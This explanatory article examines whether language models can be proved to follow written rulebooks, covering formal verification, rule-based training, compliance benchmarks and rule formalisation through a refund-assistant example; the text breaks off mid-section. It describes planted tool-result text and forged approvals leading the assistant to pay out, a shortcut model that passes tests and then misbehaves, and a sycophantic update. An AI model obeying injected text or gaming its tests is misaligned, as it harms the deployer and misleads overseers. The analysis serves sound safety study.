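# Proving that a language model will always follow written rules

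## What would a proof of compliance have to say?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and increasingly carry out actions, in response to instructions in ordinary language. The companies that develop or deploy them steer their behaviour with rulebooks. A rulebook is a document that sets out, in ordinary language, the rules a model should follow, such as what it may help with, what it must refuse and how it should treat customers. Developers and deployers find violations by testing their models against these rules, but testing does not guarantee that none remain.

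Engineers have something closer to that assurance for some computer chips and a few operating systems. They use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers. A proof of compliance would apply this practice to language models by showing that a given model never breaks a rule in a given rulebook.

To "compile" rules can mean to collect them or, in computing, to translate them into a form that a machine can run or check. A proof of compliance needs rules that have been translated into a checkable form. A legal department that gathers forty policies into one document has only collected them, and they are still in English. A person or a model has to translate them as a separate step.

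A small example makes the problem concrete. A shop runs a refund assistant on a language model. Customers write to it in a chat window, and it can look up orders and issue refunds through the shop's payment system. Its rulebook has three rules:

1. Issue no refund above $500 without a manager's approval.
2. Never output a 16-digit card number.
3. Never mislead a customer about the warranty.

The refund rule concerns an action, which the shop's payment records show. The card-number rule concerns the form of a text, which a short program can check by counting digits. The warranty rule concerns meaning. A reply can mislead by saying something false, or by saying something true but omitting an exclusion that matters to this customer, and two careful people may disagree about whether a particular reply is misleading.

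### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens it has been given at any point are its context. The model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training has set. Given a context, the network estimates the probability that each token in its dictionary comes next. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) defines a language model simply as a function from a string of tokens to a probability distribution over tokens.

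*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a toy dictionary of three words. The context is "The dog chased", and the network gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. A formula called softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

When the temperature setting $\tau$ is 1, "cat" gets a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it out. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It will draw "car" roughly one time in ten.

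The program appends the drawn token to the context and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. An answer of 300 tokens therefore results from 300 draws, and each draw changes the probabilities for all the later ones.

Rules can enter this process as text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the system prompt, a block of instructions that the deployer's software silently places before the user's text. The system prompt for Anthropic's assistant Claude is thousands of tokens long. A rule in the system prompt is more context for the network, and it shifts the probabilities of the next tokens just as the customer's complaint does.

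Jurafsky and Martin call a model that can operate other programs an agent, and they stress that it still acts by predicting tokens. When the refund assistant writes text in the agreed format for a refund, the surrounding software recognises it and calls the payment system. The payment system's reply is added to the context as text, and the model continues from there.

No step in this loop compares the output with a rule. In *Large Language Models*, a mathematical account of the technology, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) observe that the method has no built-in rigorous logical constraints and offers few guarantees. A deployer can add checks around the loop, and a developer can train the weights to make violations rare, but the loop itself only produces likely text.

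### What formal verification is

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a mathematical model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have, and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. Some tools also support a "yes" with a proof that others can check.

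The environment is easy to overlook. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a device driver, the small program that operates a printer or a disk. Its environment is the operating system, which engineers model to make their assumptions explicit. They often deliberately include behaviours that could never occur in reality. A proof that covers these extra behaviours also covers the real ones, but checking them can raise false alarms about violations that could never happen. For the refund assistant, the system is the network together with the sampling loop, and the environment includes the order database, the payment system and every customer.

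Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs but, unlike a proof, can never show that it has none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on the remark, describes exceptions. If a function has finitely many inputs, testing it on all of them proves it correct if every test passes. If someone has shown that the inputs fall into classes within which the function is either always right or always wrong, one test per class is enough.

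A language model with a limited context length has finitely many inputs, so the first exception applies in principle, but there are too many inputs for it to help in practice. Llama 3 has a dictionary of 128 thousand tokens, and some models accept contexts of up to a million tokens, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025). With a dictionary that size, there are about $10^{51}$ different inputs of just ten tokens, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Most of them are gibberish, but a proof would have to cover them too, because a customer can type gibberish.

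A proof avoids checking cases one by one by reasoning about all of them at once. For example, any two even numbers can be written as $2a$ and $2b$, and their sum is $2(a+b)$, which is also even. This argument covers infinitely many cases because it uses the structure they share. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding point about language models in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. A verifier that only feeds the model inputs and records its outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every input. To do better, it needs a set of inputs with a compact description that it can reason about.

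A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it can certify every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a search for violations that returns "certified" whenever it finds none is also complete, because a system that meets the specification has no violations to find. The search is not sound, because it may miss a violation that exists. An ordinary test suite is a verifier of this kind.

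For safety, soundness matters most. A sound verifier returns "yes" only for systems that comply, though it may return "unknown" for many compliant systems. Similarly, a filter that blocks a model's bad outputs or actions before they reach the outside world is sound if it never lets a violation through.

### The claim, written out

For the refund assistant the claim is: for every input and every possible output, no rule is broken. To make it exact, call the full record of one conversation a transcript, with the customer's messages, the model's tokens and the tool results all in order. The claim then reads

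$$\forall e \in E \;\; \forall t \in T(M,e): \quad R_1(t) \wedge R_2(t) \wedge R_3(t)$$

Here $e$ is one complete way the surroundings could behave: what the customer types at each turn and what each tool returns, given everything that has happened so far. $E$ is the set of behaviours the proof covers. $T(M,e)$ is the set of transcripts with probability above zero when the model $M$ runs in those surroundings. $R_1(t)$ is true if the transcript $t$ contains no violation of the refund rule, and $R_2$ and $R_3$ are defined likewise for the rules on card numbers and the warranty. Szász and colleagues write the goal in the same way for a network whose arithmetic varies from run to run, with one "for every" over inputs and another over all outputs that the environment can produce.

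Those two symbols $\forall$ cover a great deal.

- *Every prompt.* The customer may write in Portuguese, in rhyme, or in the style of a forged email from the manager. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, discuss a chatbot that the law requires to admit that it is not human. Customers can put the question in a practically endless number of ways ("Am I speaking with a person?", "Aren't you a chatbot?"), and the requirement covers them all.
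- *Every conversation history.* The same request can arrive as the opening message or as the forty-first, after the assistant has already apologised twice and promised to make things right.
- *Every random draw.* A reply that comes up once in a billion runs belongs to $T(M,e)$ just as the usual reply does. Softmax gives no token a probability of exactly zero, which puts the word "always" under strain for any model that samples from the full distribution.
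- *Every tool result.* The database may time out or return an order total of zero. It may also return a delivery note in which the customer has typed "refund of $900 approved by manager".

A proof has to rule out every bad transcript, because a single one refutes the claim. The shop can make this easier by shrinking $E$, for instance to conversations under 2,000 tokens with a database that never fails. This weakens the theorem, and someone has to make sure the shop's real conversations stay within those limits.

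### The three links

Even with the formula written down, a proof of compliance must establish three links between the shop's rulebook and its actual conduct: the specification must capture the rule, the network must satisfy the specification, and what is proved about the network must also hold for the deployed system.

*From the rule to the specification.* A verifier receives only the specification, not the English sentence behind it. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*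 (2026) makes the general point that traditional tools are designed to show that a program matches its specification, and offer little help in judging whether the specification matches the intention.

The refund rule has a similar gap. A natural specification is that every refund call above $500 must follow an approval entry for that order. An assistant that pays out two $300 refunds on one order without approval meets it. The English wording leaves open whether the manager would accept this or whether the rule's whole purpose was to prevent it.

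In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked what it would have meant to prove the correctness of the American missile-warning system that mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack in 1960. A program can meet its specification in full and still make this mistake if the specification leaves out the moon.

*From the specification to the network.* The proof in the narrow sense shows that a network with these particular weights meets the specification. Engineers can follow the logic of ordinary software because programmers wrote each step for a purpose, but a network consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The specification also has to correspond to something the network computes. The card-number rule meets this requirement, because "sixteen digits in a row" is a property of token sequences. "Misleading" corresponds to no quantity that anyone can simply read off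 the weights. Seshia and colleagues faced the same problem with self-driving cars when they asked how to specify a component that tells humans from other objects. They suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object. The shop could do the same with refunds, since a rule about money leaving an account does not have to mention the network.

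*From the network to the deployed system.* A proof about a network's equations may not hold for the machine that customers use, because computers round numbers. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0 when computed from left to right, because the format can't store the 1 next to so large a number. Reordering the sum as $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues use this example to explain why a network on real hardware, which may add its numbers in a different order between runs, is a different object from the network in the textbook equations.

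seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the most thorough proofs in existence, shows what a careful crossing of this link looks like. The proof establishes that the kernel's machine code does what its specification describes and nothing else. Its developers warn that a formal proof delivers exactly what its statement contains, which may differ from what anyone meant or wanted. They also publish their assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code for one type of processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as advertised. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory lies outside the theorem. For the refund assistant the list would be longer. It would include the chips, the software that runs the network on them, the payment system, and the assumption that nobody swaps in a newer version of the model next Tuesday.

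All three links must hold. If one fails, the shop can pay out $900 it should have kept, even if the theorem is correct.

### Compliance and internal adherence

The formula concerns only *compliance*, which is behaviour that breaks no rule, whatever happens inside the model to produce it. Many people who ask for a proof also want *internal adherence*, which is compliance produced by a mechanism inside the model that applies the rule, so that it extends to cases nobody has tested.

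The difference shows up when a model passes its tests by a shortcut. Suppose the shop tests the refund rule in 2,000 conversations, and the test writers paste the same note, beginning "Approved by", into every conversation with a genuine approval. A model that grants large refunds whenever those two words appear in the context, and refuses them otherwise, gets a perfect score. Then a customer writes that a friend's refund was "approved by your team last week", and the assistant sends $900. The model had been applying a different rule that happened to agree with the refund rule in all 2,000 tests. This is a practical worry, since Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which models with high benchmark scores relied on superficial cues in the test questions.

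A proof that covered every transcript would not need to identify the mechanism the model uses. The customer with the lucky friend would be a counterexample, so the shortcut model would fail. The mechanism matters when there is no proof or the proof covers only part of $E$, because good behaviour in the tested cases is then weak evidence about the rest unless we know something about how the model produced it.

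Compliance is also possible without internal adherence. If the payment system rejects every refund above $500 that lacks an approval entry, the shop complies with the refund rule even if the model repeatedly requests such refunds. The shop has no such record to check replies against for the warranty rule, so compliance with that rule depends far more on what the model has learned.

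## Why do clear written rules not guarantee that a model follows them?

Written rules can be given to the shop's refund assistant in two ways. The shop can put them in the system prompt, which precedes every conversation, or the company that trains the model can score its outputs against them and adjust the weights until violations become rare. Most commercial assistants are trained to follow a general rulebook and also get the deployer's own rules in the prompt. Both methods make violations less likely but not impossible.

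### Rules in the prompt

A rule in the payment system's code applies to every refund, whatever the customer types, but the same rule in a prompt is only part of the context. A mechanism called attention calculates how much each earlier token contributes to the model's prediction. The calculation includes the tokens of both the rule and the customer's complaint, and it doesn't guarantee the rule a minimum share. If a customer types "the manager has already approved this", those words enter the same calculation and can reduce the rule's influence.

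Developers train models to give text from the deployer priority over text from the customer, but that priority is itself a learned tendency. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under a block of rules, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving the block to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Putting rules in the system prompt therefore does not reliably make models follow them more closely, though the experiment did not test what happens when a user argues against the rules.

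Whether a model follows a rule also depends on the type of rule. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that led people through reflection exercises in a randomised trial. Some of its rules could be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, and the agent's behaviour changed when those rules changed. Rules about manner had much less effect. The agent still validated participants in 51.7% of its turns when told not to be overly agreeable, and it challenged them in 1.2% when told to ask gently challenging questions. One of the trial's prompts contained an instruction that another lacked, but this made no difference. The shop's warranty rule is closer to these rules about manner than to a sentence limit.

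### Rules in training

The best-known rulebooks used in training are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's latest revision, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what remains.

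Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026. The document states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and rank responses.

The approach comes from a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers that introduced "constitutional AI". They had a model write a response, criticise it using a written principle and revise it, and then trained the model on the revisions. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used those choices to provide the reward for further training.

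In outline, such training draws a prompt from a collection, has the model respond, has a judge score the response against the rules, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The judge is often another language model. Repeated many times, this procedure pushes up an average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim M_\theta(x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is the response of the model $M_\theta$, and $s$ is the judge's score. A proof of compliance must cover every transcript, but this formula only averages scores over the prompts in $D$, and those scores reflect the judge's opinion rather than the rule itself.

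A model can have an excellent average score and still fail every time in a rare kind of case. Suppose the collection holds ten million conversations, and in fifty of them the customer forges an email from the manager. A model that accepts all fifty forgeries as real loses five millionths of the maximum score. Training may even favour this gullibility if it also makes the model slightly more pleasant in the other conversations and the judge scores pleasant replies higher.

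The collection also contains only what someone, or some model, thought to include. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply the guidelines in its first constitution, from May 2023, to new situations. The 2026 version therefore explains the reasons behind its rules. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said it wanted models to apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically. Similarly, faithfulness in OpenAI's new Model Spec means understanding what people want, which may differ from the letter of what they asked. This approach may well improve behaviour in cases nobody foresaw, but it makes verification harder because nobody can write down in advance exactly which outputs count as good judgement.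 Anthropic's constitution does keep a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

The judge's score can also differ from the rule's intention. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) used models to judge responses against an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm, which called for a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR is what prevents the harm. Using those scores as the training reward would have taught models to withhold the instructions. A similar problem occurred in a deployed model in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted its feedback signals.

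### What training leaves in the weights

Training a model on a rulebook changes its weights, but it does not install the rulebook as a separate program that must run before each reply. The model may be able to recite a rule, but reciting it and acting on it are both outputs of the network, and the first does not guarantee the second.

For simple rules, one can at least define what it would mean for a model to have absorbed the rule. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, consider rules that a finite automaton can express. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads text one symbol at a time. For the card-number rule, it only has to keep track of how many digits in a row it has just seen. A model matches the automaton if it meets two conditions:

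- After any two texts that leave the automaton in the same state, the model's predictions differ by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.
- After two texts that leave it in different states, the model's predictions differ by at least $\delta$ on the continuations that the automaton treats differently.

A model that had learned the card-number rule would thus behave the same way after any fifteen digits, whether in an invoice or a poem, and differently after three. This standard is demanding but still probabilistic, because a model can match the automaton closely and still give the sixteenth digit a small probability. The standard also requires an automaton for the rule, and nobody has one for "misleading".

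Good behaviour in training does not show that a model has learned the written rule. It may have learned a different rule that fits every case so far, like the model that looked only for the words "Approved by". For example, if every training request for a large refund came from a customer, the model may have learned to refuse only when a customer asks. It could then send the money when a delivery note in the order database contains the words "refund $900 to this account".

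The number of policies that fit the training record grows quickly with the number of situations the record leaves out. If twenty situations never came up in training and each calls for a yes or a no, then $2^{20}$ policies, more than a million, fit the record perfectly, but only one is right in all twenty. Networks tend to learn patterns that carry over to new cases, so training does not choose among these policies at random, but there is no guarantee that it produces the intended rule. Researchers also look for evidence in a model's internals or its written reasoning, which may rule out some of the policies.

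OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the same admission.

### How often models comply

Ahmed and colleagues audited 16 models, all now old, from six developers. For each statement in a published rulebook, one model wrote test prompts, the audited model answered them, and a judge model decided whether the answers complied. When each developer's own model was the judge, Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. Google's score is hard to compare with the others because its models were tested against the rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

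In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts to test whether models follow 225 clauses of the Model Spec as it stood in March. In one prompt, the developer tells the model to answer with a single haiku whatever happens, and the user asks for three, so the model complies only if it writes one. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

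Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the numbers give trivial and serious clauses equal weight. The prompts are also simple and everyday, and none were written to trick the model. Both audits depend on models as judges, and the CPR case shows that a low score can result from the judge's error or the rule's wording.

Eliav avoided judges by using only rules that a program can check, such as a word-count range, an exact closing sentence or a list of forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays when given 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and 0% with 80. None of the other four models got above 2% with 80 rules.

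More rules give a model more chances to slip, but that explains only part of the fall in perfect essays. If Sonnet 5 had broken each rule independently at the rate implied by the 10-rule essays, about 77% of its 40-rule essays should have been perfect. Either the rules interfere with one another or each becomes harder to follow when there are many. The exact figures will not carry over to a shop, because these are mid-tier models and the rules are about style, but a company handbook can easily contain 40 rules.

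Having a model reason at length before it answers does not reliably make it follow rules better. Guo and Wolfe found that OpenAI's reasoning models were generally more compliant than its faster ones. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested how well models follow system messages when the input includes images. In that test, extra reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models but often hurt the Claude models.

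The refund assistant acts as well as writes, so the tests most similar to it are those of business agents. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking support and consulting, each with a written company policy of roughly 900 to 3,700 words. In a typical retail task, a simulated customer asks for a refund on part of an order. The agent must identify the item, check that it is eligible, ask for any missing confirmation and change only the relevant record. A program then checks the database for wrong, missing or extra changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts.

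When Li and colleagues sorted the failures, 96.4% of those by Claude Opus 5 came from trouble with tools, such as not recovering from a failed lookup, and only 2% consisted mainly of a wrong change to the records. An agent that gives up on a legitimate refund fails the customer without breaking the refund rule, so the 33.5% figure is not a violation rate.

*BizAgentBench* (2026) separates these outcomes by scoring whether the agent reached its goal, followed the required process and complied with protection rules. Claude Opus 5 passed on all three in 64% of runs and broke a process or protection requirement in 4%. In the remaining 32%, it broke no such requirement but did not reach the goal. The 4% is the relevant figure for compliance, but it comes from two of fifty runs, too few to tell a rate of 1% from one of 10%.

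### Fifty runs in a row

Even a high rate per run leaves a good chance of a violation over a working day. If a model complies in 98% of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that it complies in all of 50 is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The shop would have only about a one in three chance of getting through fifty conversations without a violation. To have a 99% chance of getting through a thousand, it would need a model that follows the rules in about 99.999% of them.

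Benchmarks now measure this directly by repeating each task and counting only the tasks on which every attempt succeeds. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced the measure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single try and on 25% when all eight tries had to succeed. Newer models show the same kind of drop. The last column of the table gives the expected result if every run of every task had the same independent chance of success.

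| Model and test | One try | All tries | If runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, τ-bench, 8 tries | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, *BizAgentBench*, 3 tries | 61.3% | 40.0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5, Li and colleagues, 20 tries | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, Li and colleagues, 20 tries | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.002% |

The agents did far better than they would have if their failures were independent, because the failures cluster. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on nearly half the tasks, so all its failures fell on the rest. These figures count all failures, most of which broke no rules. But if violations cluster in the same way, a shop whose customers rarely bring up the difficult situations will see fewer violations than the calculation with 98% suggests. A customer who finds one of those situations can return to it and tell others. Li and colleagues simulated cooperative customers,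 so their tests do not measure what happens when someone looks for such situations.

Models can be inconsistent on short tasks too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of the same question. The exam mostly doesn't test rule-following, since only 52 of the prompts concern formatting or negative instructions, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The researchers also built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, the results show that a model can be capable of a simple task without doing it correctly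 every time.

### When measured reliability is enough

Nobody has proved that human shop assistants always follow the refund rule either. Shops train them, review their mistakes, limit what they can do alone, and accept some losses. One can reasonably ask why a language model should need more than these measures.

Many uses of a language model don't require a guarantee that it will follow its rules. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 refund requests a month and wrongly pays out on one in every thousand, at an average loss of $200. Those mistakes cost $2,000 a month, which may be less than paying someone to check every request. Measured reliability is a sensible standard when a single mistake does little harm, someone will notice and can correct it, and the people writing to the model gain little by provoking one. Examples include sorting incoming mail, drafting replies that an employee reads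 before sending, and keeping to a house style.

Such a standard still requires careful testing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends running tests repeatedly, with more runs where mistakes have greater consequences, and setting minimum acceptable results before testing starts. It also keeps the measures separate, so that a good score for task success cannot hide a poor one for following rules. *READY or Not* (2026) also accounts for human oversight. The deployer sets a reliability target and then looks for the cheapest form of oversight that meets it. The shop might find that the assistant can handle refunds under $100 alone if an employee reviews the others. Statistical methods can estimate how strongly the test results support such a target, but the estimate holds only while customers resemble the test cases.

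A measured compliance rate is a weaker reason to trust a model when one violation does lasting harm, such as leaking a card number, or when someone can profit from finding an exception. The refund limit attracts people who will try forty wordings until one works, and a rate measured on ordinary customers is poor evidence of how the model will respond to them.

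## Can rules in ordinary language be turned into statements that can be proved?

Some customers will look for ways around the refund limit, so the shop has reason to want more than a measured compliance rate. A proof needs a precise specification, but the shop's rulebook is in English. Translating a rule from ordinary language into a specification is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when a language model does it. Models now do this quickly and cheaply, but checking that the specification means the same as the English is much harder.

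### Why rules resist translation

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Hart later described legal language as having open texture, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced. It refers to the possibility that any word about the world will turn out to be vague when an unexpected case comes up, such as an electric scooter under a park rule written in 1958.

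The wording of the refund rule has open texture too, even though the number in it makes it look precise. Store credit may or may not count as a refund, and a shift supervisor may or may not count as a manager. Each condition in a formula is either true or false of each case, so whoever formalises the rule has to decide every borderline case, including the ones the shop never considered.

Rules also have exceptions that nobody wrote down. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, answered Hart with the case of a working military truck that a group wants to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. The card-number rule has the same problem. Taken literally, it lets the assistant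 output an American Express number, which has 15 digits, and a program that enforces it by counting digits would also block a harmless 16-digit parcel number.

Rules can also conflict with each other. An, Bayless and colleagues formalised the refund policy of the airline Ryanair in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The policy states near the beginning that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists special circumstances in which they do, such as being denied boarding. A human reader treats the later passage as an exception to the earlier one, but software that translated the policy piece by piece produced two rules that contradict each other for every passenger who was denied boarding.

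Terms that refer to intentions or effects are the hardest to formalize. Whether a reply misleads a customer, for example, depends on what the customer comes to believe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, gives the examples "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions". What counts as sensitive or harmful depends on context, which the researchers consider formal policy languages unable to express. A translator can add a condition called "misleading" to the logic, but a person or a trained classifier must then decide whether each reply meets it. Harm in the physical world is even harder to specify, which matters for proposals to verify whole systems.

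### Two readings of the refund rule

The rule "issue no refund above $500 without a manager's approval" can limit each refund or the total refunded on an order. Suppose an order has two refunds of $r_1$ and $r_2$ dollars, and let $a$ be true if a manager has approved refunds on that order. The two readings are:

$$A:\quad (r_1 \le 500 \lor a) \land (r_2 \le 500 \lor a)$$

$$B:\quad (r_1 + r_2 \le 500) \lor a$$

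An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can show whether the two readings differ. The program takes a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, and searches for values that make it true. It either returns such values or reports that none exist. To find a case that satisfies the per-refund reading but breaks the per-order reading, the shop gives the solver the formula $A \land \neg B$.

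For $B$ to be false, the total must exceed 500 and $a$ must be false. Without approval, $A$ requires both refunds to be at most 500. The solver now needs two numbers, neither above 500, whose sum is above 500. One answer is $r_1 = r_2 = 300$. (It might return 500 and 1 instead, since any solution will do.)

The shop can also have the solver look for the opposite case, $B \land \neg A$, where one refund is above $500 but the total is not. The solver finds $r_1 = 600$ and $r_2 = -200$, because nothing in the formulas prevents a negative refund. Once the shop adds the condition that refunds cannot be negative, the solver finds no solution, because one refund above $500 then always puts the total above $500. This proves, for every pair of non-negative amounts, that the per-order reading is the stricter of the two.

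The solver cannot determine which reading the shop meant, because neither formula contains that information. The manager may not want to be told when a customer returns a $300 coat and, a month later, $300 boots from the same order. But if the rule is meant to limit how much a fraudster can take, the total matters more, and perhaps the shop should add up refunds across all of a customer's orders. The person who wrote the rule may know which reading they meant. If they never thought about it, the shop has to make a new decision.

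### Amazon's policy checker

An and colleagues built a commercial system called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Most of them work for Amazon Web Services, which sells it, so the results below are the company's evaluation of its own product. The system works as follows:

1. A program splits the policy document into passages.
2. A language model translates each passage into logical rules and defines the variables they need. It gets another try if the syntax is wrong.
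3. The program merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and combines the rules into one policy model.
4. People can inspect the rules, try them on test questions and correct them. This step is optional.
5. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise and a conclusion. By default, the system goes on only if all three translations agree.
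6. An SMT solver checks the conclusion against the policy. An answer is "valid" if it follows from the premise and the policy, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false depending on facts that the exchange leaves out.

In one example, a park has senior discounts, a low season and credits that visitors can buy at a discount and spend on admission. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season, and the chatbot says no. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted that answer. The solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the total cost to just under $35.34, so the senior has enough. Once the rules are written in logic, a solver is very good at searching for combinations like this.

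For the main test, An and colleagues took questions about 59 documents with human-written answers and made some of the answers wrong, for example by removing a necessary condition. This gave 377 valid examples and 186 others. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions in all. No person corrected the policy models beforehand. The table compares ARc with a version that translates each answer only once, and with three language models that judge the answer directly and must all agree.

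| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers wrongly approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three model judges | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

An and colleagues report this as 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. In the usual sense, a sound verifier never certifies a violation, so ten wrong approvals make ARc unsound. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on their measure. They acknowledge this and report that ARc approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Its advantage over the model judges comes mostly from approving less, since its approvals were only slightly more reliable than theirs. An and colleagues argue that this suits regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more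 harm than sending a customer to an employee. They also caution that answers altered by a formula may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

Human correction of the rules helped in a smaller test of 62 cases on the Ryanair policy. Before correction, ARc approved 11 of 44 correct answers and made two wrong approvals. After several hours of correction, it approved 20 correct answers and made no wrong approvals, though the people correcting the rules had already run some of the test cases. They also found questions that the policy doesn't settle. For example, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight.

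### Writing rules for an agent's actions

ARc checks answers, but the refund rule concerns an action. Amazon Web Services also developed Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model write Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the organisation's written policy. Two critics then reviewed each draft. The "hard" critic was ordinary software that looked for syntax errors, contradictory rules and rules with no effect. The "soft" critic was a language model that judged whether the rules matched the meaning of the original text. The model that wrote the draft then revised it in response to their comments.

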